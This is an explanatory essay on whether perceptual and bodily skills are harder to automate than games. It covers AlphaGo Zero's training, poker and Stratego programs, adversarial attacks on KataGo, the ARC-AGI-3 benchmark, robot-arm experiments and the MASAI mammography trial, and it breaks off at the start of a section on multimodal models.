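# Are perceptual and bodily skills harder to automate than games?

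## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics have long suspected that skills of seeing, touching and moving are harder to automate than game mastery, meaning play at or above the level of the best humans in a game with fixed rules and a score. This suspicion is usually called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In chess, for example, a program takes in a position as a list of pieces and squares and puts out a move, and such programs passed the best human players years ago. A robot that plays on a wooden board must also find the right piece with its cameras, grip it without toppling it, and move it to the right square.

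Moravec (1991) used the chess example himself in *The Universal Robot*. He described two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon University that played among the top 100 in the world, provided that someone typed in the moves. He added that the robotics of the day could offer "only a complex and unreliable machine" for finding and moving the pieces of an ordinary chess set.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, put one wooden king on an otherwise empty board and gave a low-cost, 3D-printed arm instructions such as "Move the king from e4 to a5", so the task required no strategy. The king is awkward to handle because its base is 20 mm wide and a grasp a few millimetres off its axis knocks it over. The arm's printed links also bend by up to 2 cm under load, so it cannot position itself precisely without visual feedback. In the best result on the real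 arm, the king reached its square in 18 of 25 trials. A stiffer machine designed only for chess would presumably do better, but Kripner and Straka did not test one.

### What Moravec claimed

The classic statement of the claim is in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Computers, he wrote, can fairly easily reach "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", whereas it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Moravec built robots and knew the field's history. By 1965 programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Moravec recalled that even the best of these programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and sometimes failed. He thought evolution explained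 the difference, since animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, while humans have had very little time to get good at reasoning. By 1991 he had put rough numbers on the gap. He estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow pursuits like chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

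Others had reached much the same view. Marvin Minsky, who had helped build a block-stacking robot at MIT in the late 1960s, wrote in "Easy Things Are Hard", a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, that many everyday problems turned out to be more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults find hard. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that early AI researchers had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated scientists found challenging, and left out things a small child does without effort, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair.

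The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan does not accept the paradox as fact. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines, and the result would depend heavily on the sample. Many tasks are easy for both (measuring how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts). Researchers tend to find both kinds uninteresting, and once these are left out of the sample, the remaining tasks will show Moravec's pattern almost automatically.

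This objection is weaker against a comparison that names its two groups in advance, as a comparison of games with perceptual and bodily expertise does. But it still applies, because someone has to choose the games and the kinds of expertise, and decide what "hard" means.

### What the machine receives and what it must do

A clean state is a situation that reaches the machine exactly and completely as data, such as a chess position entered at a keyboard. Perfect information is a property of the game itself, meaning that every player can see everything relevant to the next move. People easily confuse the two. Poker lacks perfect information because opponents hide their cards, yet an online poker program receives everything its player is allowed to know, including its own cards and all the bets, as exact data. A program that views a wooden chessboard through a camera is playing a game of perfect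 information, but it lacks a clean state because it has to work out from an image where the pieces stand.

A task is perception-heavy when its main difficulty is working out the situation from images, sound, touch or other sensor signals. It is body-bound when a machine can do it only by moving and applying force in the physical world. Many tasks are both, to different degrees, so it makes sense to treat these as separate axes.

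| Task | How much the machine must perceive | How much it must move |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, by keyboard | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Poker, online | Almost nothing, though some cards stay hidden | Nothing |
| Reading a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) | A great deal: faint signs of cancer in varied tissue | Nothing |
| Table tennis | A great deal, within a fraction of a second | A great deal, at speed but with little force |
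| Plumbing | A great deal, partly by touch and often out of sight | A great deal, with force and in cramped spaces |
| Surgery | A great deal, in soft tissue that shifts and bleeds | Small movements with finely controlled force |

These placements are rough judgments. On the first axis, a mammogram does not count as a clean state. The computer receives the file perfectly, as a grid of numbers, but the situation that matters is whether the patient has a tumour, and none of the numbers records that.

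The movement column also groups together tasks of very different difficulty, and the amount of motion in a task seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is for a robot. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg observes in *Marketing's Paradox*, an article from the automation trade association A3, that humanoid robots can dance and do backflips, yet nobody sees them button a shirt.

None of the six examples combines a lot of movement with very little to perceive, but some jobs in car factories do. Moravec listed spray painting and spot welding among the few profitable jobs for robots in 1991. Such jobs suit robots because the production line brings each car body to a known place, which gives the robot something close to a clean state.

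A system can also fail on one axis and not the other within a single task. In *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, a GPT model had to pick out a particular calibration weight and move it. It chose the correct weight in all ten trials but completed the task in eight, because the weight slipped or fell from the gripper in the other two. A score that recorded only success or failure would not have shown that both failures came from holding the weight rather than choosing it.

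### Three meanings of "harder", and three of "doing it"

People who call one skill harder to automate than another often mean that machines reach a given level in it later. Most retellings of the paradox use the word this way. Reviewing his own forecasts after a decade, Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, found that the near-term ones had held up with "one big exception", which was that no mobile robots had arrived to help around the house. Dates are unreliable evidence, however, because they depend on how many people worked on a problem and with what equipment. Computer recognition of objects in images lagged for decades and then improved abruptly around 2012. According to AI as Normal Technology, most of the scientific ideas behind the jump went back to the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but researchers had lacked the use of graphics processors.

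"Harder" can also mean that a skill takes more data, computing or engineering to automate. Kripner and Straka's experiments with the king-moving arm give a small measurement of this. They took a large pretrained model and trained it further on 128 moves that a person had made by steering the arm from a distance (teleoperation). It succeeded in 2 of 25 trials. When they trained the same model first on 10,000 simulated moves and then on the same 128 human ones, it succeeded in 18. The first version's failures were therefore due at least partly to too little practice, and supplying enough took thousands of examples for one piece on one board.

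In the remaining sense, a skill is harder to automate if machines perform it less reliably at a given date. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, or the amount of work done between failures, under ordinary working conditions. Measuring it precisely takes many trials. With 18 successes in 25 attempts, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 52% to 86%, too wide to show whether the machine succeeds about half the time or much more often.

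The meanings can lead to different conclusions. Robot arms picked up blocks in the early 1970s, so block-handling is an old achievement by the date of first success, but not by reliability. Confusion over which meaning is at issue probably explains a fair amount of the disagreement between people who have watched an impressive robot video and people who have tried to run the robot.

"Doing a task" can mean doing it once, doing it at expert level, or doing it more cheaply than a person. Benchmarks have begun to measure some of these separately. *RoboTeam* (2026), which tests AI agents that control many robot arms, counts a task as complete if the final arrangement is correct, regardless of how many retries it took. It separately reports how many steps and grasps failed and how much time and computing the run used.

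Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, make similar separations on real hardware. They gave nine general-purpose models, of the kind that power chatbots, direct control of a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model had 20 trials per task and at most 40 actions per trial. The best mean scores were between 45% and 48%. These scores mostly reflect partial progress, since full completion was relatively rare and models got credit for each stage they reached, even if they later undid the work. Between July and October 2026, the best mean score doubled roughly every 54 days, and the lowest cost per completed stage fell by a factor of about six.

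A machine can succeed at a task but be slow and expensive. Leet and colleagues describe an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controlling similar arms, succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight variants of tasks like assembly and towel folding, but took tens of minutes and dollars to do so. On this evidence, a machine can fold a towel, but not yet quickly or cheaply enough to be useful to a laundry.

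### Infants and experts

None of those tasks needs an expert. Any healthy adult can stack bowls, and Moravec went further by comparing adult performance at games and tests with the abilities of a one-year-old. The question here concerns trained specialists, such as the radiologist reading the mammogram, the surgeon or the plumber. A machine's failure to match an infant does not, in general, mean that it cannot match a surgeon.

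An expert's task can be easier for a machine than a toddler's, because experts often work on a narrow problem in an orderly setting. A radiologist, for example, looks at a standard kind of image to answer a definite question. A program can have the perceptual skill to answer that question without a toddler's ability to cross a cluttered room, recognise the family cat and pick up a biscuit.

This is much less clear for expertise that depends on the body. A plumber's training builds on what every small child learns about reaching, gripping and staying upright. No plumbing course teaches these abilities because every apprentice already has them, but a robot doesn't. If an engineer can't arrange the job to avoid them, the robot needs them before it can start on the trade. The expert task is then at least as hard as the infant one, because it requires the same abilities plus what apprentices spend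 years learning.

The shift to experts also changes the standard of comparison for bodily skills. Game-playing machines are usually measured against the best player in the world. Comparing their results with a robot's attempt at an ordinary chore pairs the machines' strongest area with a task that people do casually. Success or failure at the chore also doesn't show how the robot would compare with a specialist.

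### How machines learn to act

Most systems on both sides of this comparison use neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes these values gradually until the inputs produce the desired outputs. The network that moved the king has 4.1 billion adjustable values.

A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what a machine observes into its next action. A chess policy turns a position into a move. In Kripner and Straka's experiment, the policy takes two camera images, the positions of the arm's joints, the written instruction and the stage the move has reached, and outputs a sequence of 50 target positions for the joints. The arm carries out ten of these before the policy takes new inputs. A network that turns images and an instruction into robot movements is called a vision-language-action model.

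Kripner and Straka trained a policy by having it copy recorded demonstrations. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Moravec sketched the idea in 1991 with a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef. A "pain" program makes the robot less likely to repeat what it has just done, while a "pleasure" program makes it more likely to repeat actions that go well. The robot eventually starts using its other hand.

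Trial and error on a real machine is slow and breaks things, so researchers often use a simulator, a program that computes what would happen if the machine took a given action. Moravec foresaw this too, and imagined the robot rehearsing its beef Stroganoff many times in simulation before it touched a real knife. In the king-moving study, a person had to reset the king by hand after each attempt on the real arm, while in the simulator every model could run 1,000 graded trials. The best model completed 64% of them.

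However, a simulator leaves things out, so a policy trained in one often does worse on the real machine. This loss is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Comparing the 64% in simulation with the 18 of 25 on the real arm does not measure the gap, because the king stood up to 8 mm off-centre in the simulated trials and exactly centred in the real ones, and the real policy had extra training on human demonstrations. Chess played on a keyboard has no such gap, because a program of the game's rules is already a complete simulator.

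## How machines came to beat humans at games

Chess programs used the rules of the game as a simulator for decades before any of them taught itself to play. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the standard design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead by trying out moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores how good each resulting position is. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this design, with an evaluation function that human experts had refined by hand.

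The design did much less well in Go, where programs stayed around strong amateur level for years. Then in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one, about a decade earlier than experts had expected. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), AlphaGo first learned from 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, which makes it the clearest case for finding out what a machine needs to master a game.

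### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move and learns from it

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a paper published in October 2017, describe a system with one neural network and one search procedure. The network takes in a position *s* and puts out two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable values, which start out random. The network takes in the position as a 19 × 19 grid with 17 layers, which record where each side's stones stand now, where they stood on the previous seven turns, and whose turn it is. The output *p* is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output *v* is a number between −1 (a sure loss for the player to move) and +1 (a sure win).

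The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in the main experiment meant 1,600 simulations per move, taking about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it comes to a position that the search has not yet examined. For every move *a* from a position *s*, the program stores the network's probability P, the number of earlier simulations that took the move, N, and the average value of the positions they led to, Q. At each step it takes the move with the highest total of

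Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum under the root counts the visits to moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. U is higher for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move is visited more. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The program then updates N and Q for every move along the path, counting what is good for one player as bad for the other.

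To see how the two parts work, suppose a position has three legal moves, *c* is 1, and the search has run nine simulations, so the square root is 3.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 3 ÷ 7 = 0.26 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 | −0.05 |

The tenth simulation therefore follows B, although the network gave A twice the probability. Suppose the opponent has a strong reply, and the new position is worth −0.5 to the player choosing the move. B's average over three visits drops to 0.10 and its total to about 0.34. A's total has risen to 0.37, so the eleventh simulation follows A.

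Suppose that after 1,600 simulations A has 400 visits, B has 1,150 and C has 50. The search turns these counts into probabilities of 25%, 72% and 3%, which the paper calls π. In training, the program picks each of its first 30 moves at random using probabilities found this way, so that the games differ. After that it plays the most visited move.

AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of its training games (self-play). At the end of a game the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, the loss:

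l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c′‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If the network had given the position above a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term would be 0.8², or 0.64. The second term penalises the network for assigning probabilities that differ from the search's proportions. It is 1.07 in the example, and would fall to 0.69 if the network's probabilities were 25%, 72% and 3%. The last term keeps the adjustable values small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

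AlphaGo Zero's training method works because search usually finds better moves than the neural network alone. Training the network to imitate the search improves the network, which in turn improves the next search. After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The program still needed search after training. A larger version that trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a gap of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015.

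AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the parts that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had rotated and reflected the board to turn each position into eight, which doesn't work in chess because pawns move only forward. They also had the network predict draws. A later account of the same system, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reports that AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program already well above human level, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

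### A hundred careers of practice

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* estimates that Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games by the time he faced AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run, about a hundred times as many as Lee had, and 29 million in its 40-day run. In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go.

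The comparison looks worse for the machine if we judge its play after a human amount of practice. At its average rate, AlphaGo Zero played 50,000 games, the estimate for Lee's whole career, in about 45 minutes. Silver and colleagues show a game from three hours into training, when it had played about four times that many. It was still chasing captures greedily, "much like a human beginner".

Comparing Lee's practice with AlphaGo Zero's isn't entirely fair, since Lee had teachers, books and several thousand years of accumulated Go knowledge, while AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. The number of games needed isn't fixed, either. KataGo, a later open-source program, is several orders of magnitude more efficient than some earlier imitations of AlphaZero, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). Still, AlphaGo Zero's result depended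 on more practice than any person could get, and the game made that practice easy to generate.

### What the game supplied

The AlphaGo Zero paper lists all the knowledge about Go that its programmers built in. The list is short, and its main item is "perfect knowledge of the game rules". The rules supplied more than it might seem, however. Together with a fast computer they gave the program five things:

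- An exact state. The grid of stones is the whole situation, apart from a few recent positions that matter because Go forbids repetition.
- A simulator that is the real game. When the program tries a move in its search, the resulting position is exactly the one that the move would produce in a match.
- Free resets. A new game starts from an empty board at once, and a lost game damages nothing.
- Fast play. If a game lasts 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move come to about 12 years of continuous play. The program finished in three days because many copies could play at the same time.
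- An indisputable score. A few lines of code decide who won.

Even in Go, researchers had to choose scoring rules that suited a computer. Human players usually stop once they agree which stones are dead, and a computer can't easily check such an agreement. Silver and colleagues therefore trained the program under Tromp-Taylor rules, which define a score for any final position.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on the fairness of contests between humans and machines, objects to the claim that AlphaGo Zero learned from nothing. The system could not have learned the rules of Go or the idea of searching a tree of moves, though people can learn both. The objection seems right, and it matters for tasks outside games, where nobody can supply a complete set of rules.

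### Games with hidden information

Chess and Go are also both games of perfect information. Perhaps this made them easy for machines, and the five ingredients were only a convenience. Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applied most directly to games of this kind.

Hidden information makes a game harder for a program to play well. The value of a chess position does not depend on how the players reached it, but the value of betting on a weak hand in poker depends on how often the bettor bluffs, because that affects what the opponent believes. The best strategy often involves randomness, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player can be beaten. A program therefore has to balance its play across all the hands it might hold, rather than just look for the best move with the hand it has.

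Machines first overcame this in poker. In January 2017 Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In 2019 Pluribus, by the same researchers, won at six-player tables, including 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time.

Stratego hides much more, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and the opponent usually learns a piece's identity only when it fights. Perolat and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in 2022 and reached third place in the site's all-time ranking. DeepNash played at an expert level but was not clearly better than the best humans. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement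 Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota and colleagues (2025) reported a system that played far above the top human level and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

StarCraft II is a video game in which players see only the parts of the map near their own units and must act continuously. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games. In 2019 it reached the top league and rated above 99.8% of ranked players, under limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could view at once. These results did not show that it could beat the world's best player.

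In April 2019, OpenAI Five won two straight games of Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, against OG, the reigning world champions. Both teams had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and the organisers had removed some of its mechanics. OpenAI estimated that the system trained on roughly 45,000 years of play over ten months. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) reports that the project used 172,800 processor cores and 1,536 graphics processors at its peak.

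### Was it perfect information, or the simulator and the score?

These results are strong evidence against perfect information as the explanation for machines' success at games. Hidden information did make the problem harder. Poker required different mathematics, and AlphaStar fell short of a clear win over the very best players. But machines still reached top human level soon afterward, with Libratus doing so in poker less than a year after AlphaGo's match with Lee.

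All of these programs still had the simulator, the resets, the fast play and the score. A computer can deal a new poker hand as easily as it can clear a Go board, and the number of chips won is a clear score. The programs also still had a clean state. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that computer players in video games usually receive information about objects directly and do not have to perceive anything. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both worked mainly from such data, not from the picture on the screen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, treats beating the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen as a separate milestone.

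An exact state may not be essential either, at least in simple games. In 2013 a neural network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels. After hundreds of hours of practice, it outperformed professional game testers on 47% of the games, according to the survey. The pixels came directly from the game program, so they had none of the glare, blur or obstructions that can affect camera images.

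A program can also look ahead without using the exact rules of the game. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) searched with its own learned model of what each move would lead to, and matched or exceeded AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. But it learned that model by playing millions of games in a simulator that still enforced the rules, started each new game and determined the winner.

In all of these experiments, the machine could practice quickly, restart at will and get a reliable score. These conditions were probably the main reason machines succeeded, but the game results cannot prove it, because no experiment took them away. The test would be a game in which each attempt takes real time and can break something, as happens when players need a body. The robot arm that moved a king gives some idea of the difference, because a person had to set the piece upright after every real attempt.

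### Strange strategies that beat Go programs

Unlimited practice still left KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, with a weakness. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat it. Their attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The resulting attack lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring, which KataGo fails to predict.

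When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the attacker won 95.7% of games. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human experts learned to carry out the strategy unaided, and the project's page on its *Vision transformer* experiment lists five other strong Go programs that are vulnerable to the same strategy.

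An earlier attack by the same group got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while it was behind under Tromp-Taylor rules, though it would have been comfortably ahead if a human had removed the dead stones. The computable score that had made training possible was thus also a weakness. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after they had blocked this one with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass.

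The weakness proved hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses and trained new attackers that beat each one.

KataGo's developer had been training it against the ring attack since December 2022, by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting versions beat the original attacker, but a new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. With 65,536 simulations, the same attacker won only 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The developer then added examples of the new attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues produced another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

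Next they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final defender could defend against all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker won 42% of games when the defender used 65,536 simulations. A separate new attacker won 81% when the defender used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096, according to the project's page on *Iterated adversarial training*. So the training gave some protection when the defender also had plenty of time to search.

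The remaining possible cause was the type of network, because all the vulnerable programs used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different type, the vision transformer, and it also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself may never encounter positions that its usual play avoids.

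These programs are still better than people at Go. They beat professionals in ordinary games, and it took an opponent built to defeat them to expose the weakness. A plumbing job involves no such opponent, but the result does show that a system can perform very well on average and still make blunders that a novice would avoid. Millions of games with perfect data did not prevent such blunders in Go, so there is little reason to expect a robot to avoid them after a few thousand practice attempts.

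### Games whose rules the player must discover

Every program described so far was given the rules or learned them from millions of games. People can sit down at an unfamiliar video game, press a few buttons and work out how to play. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this ability. It consists of small games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning, and then how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system can't score well by trying everything.

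Humans can solve all of the games. The best general-purpose model at the time of release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% by 24 July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, as the Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Until the later results, the 0.50% score looked like strong support for the view that machines master games only when someone gives them the rules or enormous amounts of practice.

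The same report gives Astra a second score from the same day, 99.9%, obtained with a different harness. A harness is the software that shows the model each new state of the game, passes back its chosen action and controls how much of the earlier turns it can still consult. The Foundation's Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so its score of 62.7% is the one to compare with the scores from March and July. The other harness, called Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for managing a long record of past turns. Such a record matters a great deal in a game without instructions, because a player who loses track of what an earlier action did has to discover it again. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% therefore comes from the change of harness, not from progress over time, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It suggests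 that a good part of what Astra lacked on the Standard harness was a usable record of its earlier turns, not the ability to infer rules.

Unknown rules held machines back for much less time than the scores in March suggested. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are still much easier for a machine than work in a kitchen or on a building site. The model receives the grid as exact data, the same action in the same situation has the same effect, and a mistake uses up a move but breaks nothing.

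## Expert perception without a body

Reading a mammogram takes no more movement than playing chess at a keyboard, so it helps show how much of the difficulty of expert work comes from perception alone. Researchers call the problem partially observable because the image alone does not establish whether the woman has cancer.

Poker also involves hidden information, and machines mastered it. But the rules of poker fix which cards are in the deck, so a program can calculate exactly how likely each hidden hand is before the betting starts. Breast imaging has no comparable rules for calculating how likely a tumour of a given size is to appear as a particular pattern of grey in a particular breast.

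### Working out a hidden state

A machine that cannot see the state can keep a belief, which is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state. After it takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*, it updates the belief *b* like this:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum runs over all the old states *s*. T is the probability that the action turns state *s* into state *s′*, and O is the probability of observing *o* if *s′* is now the true state. The divisor makes the new probabilities add up to one. In chess at a keyboard the belief gives one position a probability of 1, so there is nothing to infer. On a single X-ray the patient's condition does not change while someone looks at it, so T drops out and Bayes' rule remains:

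P(cancer | finding) = P(finding | cancer) · P(cancer) / P(finding)

MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, provides a realistic example. Pairs of radiologists working without AI found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that another 1.76 per 1,000 had cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed later. The prior, the probability of cancer before anyone looks at the image, is therefore about 6.8 in 1,000.

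The medical reference service epocrates gives the pairs' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) as 73.8%. Their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) was 98.5%. Suppose they see an ambiguous shadow and recall the woman for more tests. Per 1,000 women, these figures give:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5.0 | 14.9 | 19.9 |
| Not recalled | 1.8 | 978.3 | 980.1 |

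The probability that the recalled woman has cancer, called the posterior, is 5.0 ÷ 19.9, or about 25%. A follow-up ultrasound scan might be right 90% of the time, both for women with cancer and for women without it. If its errors are unrelated to the mammogram's, a positive scan raises the probability of cancer from 25% to 75%.

The prior matters as much as the image. If a woman has found a lump and her prior probability of cancer is 10%, the same shadow raises it to about 85%. In a test set where half the women have cancer, the shadow raises it to 98%. Researchers often build test sets that way, so a program's alarms could be nearly always right in a published test but wrong most of the time in a screening clinic, where far fewer women have cancer.

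### What labelled images made possible

To apply the formula directly, a programmer would have to supply O, the probability of every possible image given each possible disease, which nobody knows how to write down. A neural network doesn't need O, because it learns to estimate the probability of each answer from the image itself. Training it requires a large number of images labelled with the right answer, and a fixed list of possible answers.

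In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton showed that the method worked by training a network on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that online workers had sorted into categories. In that year's competition, the network could make five guesses per photograph from 1,000 categories. It missed the right one 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best networks had error rates below 5%, which is roughly the rate of a person who had practised on the same test.

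Some expert skills were automated soon afterwards. In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a street-level photograph and mark on a map where they think it was taken. The best players have learned to recognise countries by their road markings, utility poles and soil. In 2023 three Stanford students and their professor built PIGEON, a network trained on 400,000 images from 100,000 places. It put more than 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the right spot, ranked in the top 0.01% of players, and won all six of its games against Trevor Rainbolt, one of the best-known professionals.

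PIGEON had no exact state to work from, but it shared other advantages with game programs. Every street-level image comes with its coordinates, so no one has to label it by hand, and the distance between the guess and the true place gives an indisputable score. This suggests the hypothesis that machines should overtake experts in perceptual tasks quickly where labelled examples are plentiful and the question is fixed, and more slowly where cases are rare, equipment varies, or the correct answer is known only much later. Radiology includes tasks of both kinds.

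### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* notes that radiologists are still overworked nearly ten years later and that Hinton has had to retract his prediction. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year and that radiologists' average income had risen by 48% since 2015.

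One reason is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They also supervise scans, decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and teach. Cheaper or faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. Hospitals also need someone to be legally responsible for the diagnosis.

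For these reasons, the number of radiologists is poor evidence of how hard their images are to read. The profession might still grow even if a program could read every X-ray better than any human. Hinton's wrong forecast about jobs therefore doesn't show that he was wrong about perception, which needs a separate test.

### The MASAI trial

In screening programmes like Sweden's and Germany's, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The work is repetitive. A radiologist in Germany's programme interprets hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Reading mammograms is also close to ideal for machine learning because it involves one kind of image, one main question and large archives.

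Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported mammography screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones. Lund University says the program also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. A radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test the program alone.

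The AI group's readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. Finding more cancers isn't always good, since some would never have caused harm. The expert panel behind the European position paper thinks the gain was mostly real, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive.

Interval cancers are a stricter measure. Screening misses these cancers, and doctors diagnose them before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) is the trial's final analysis. According to HealthDay, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial aimed to show that AI support was not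 meaningfully worse than double reading, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

So one radiologist with a program can replace two radiologists for most mammograms, with results at least as good. This is strong evidence that a machine can do much of an expert's perceptual work when the question is narrow. MASAI wasn't designed to test whether the program could work without the remaining radiologist.

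### General models on hard cases

Unlike Transpara, which answers one question about one kind of image, multimodal models take in pictures as well as text and will attempt any question about any image. People already send them their own medical scans.

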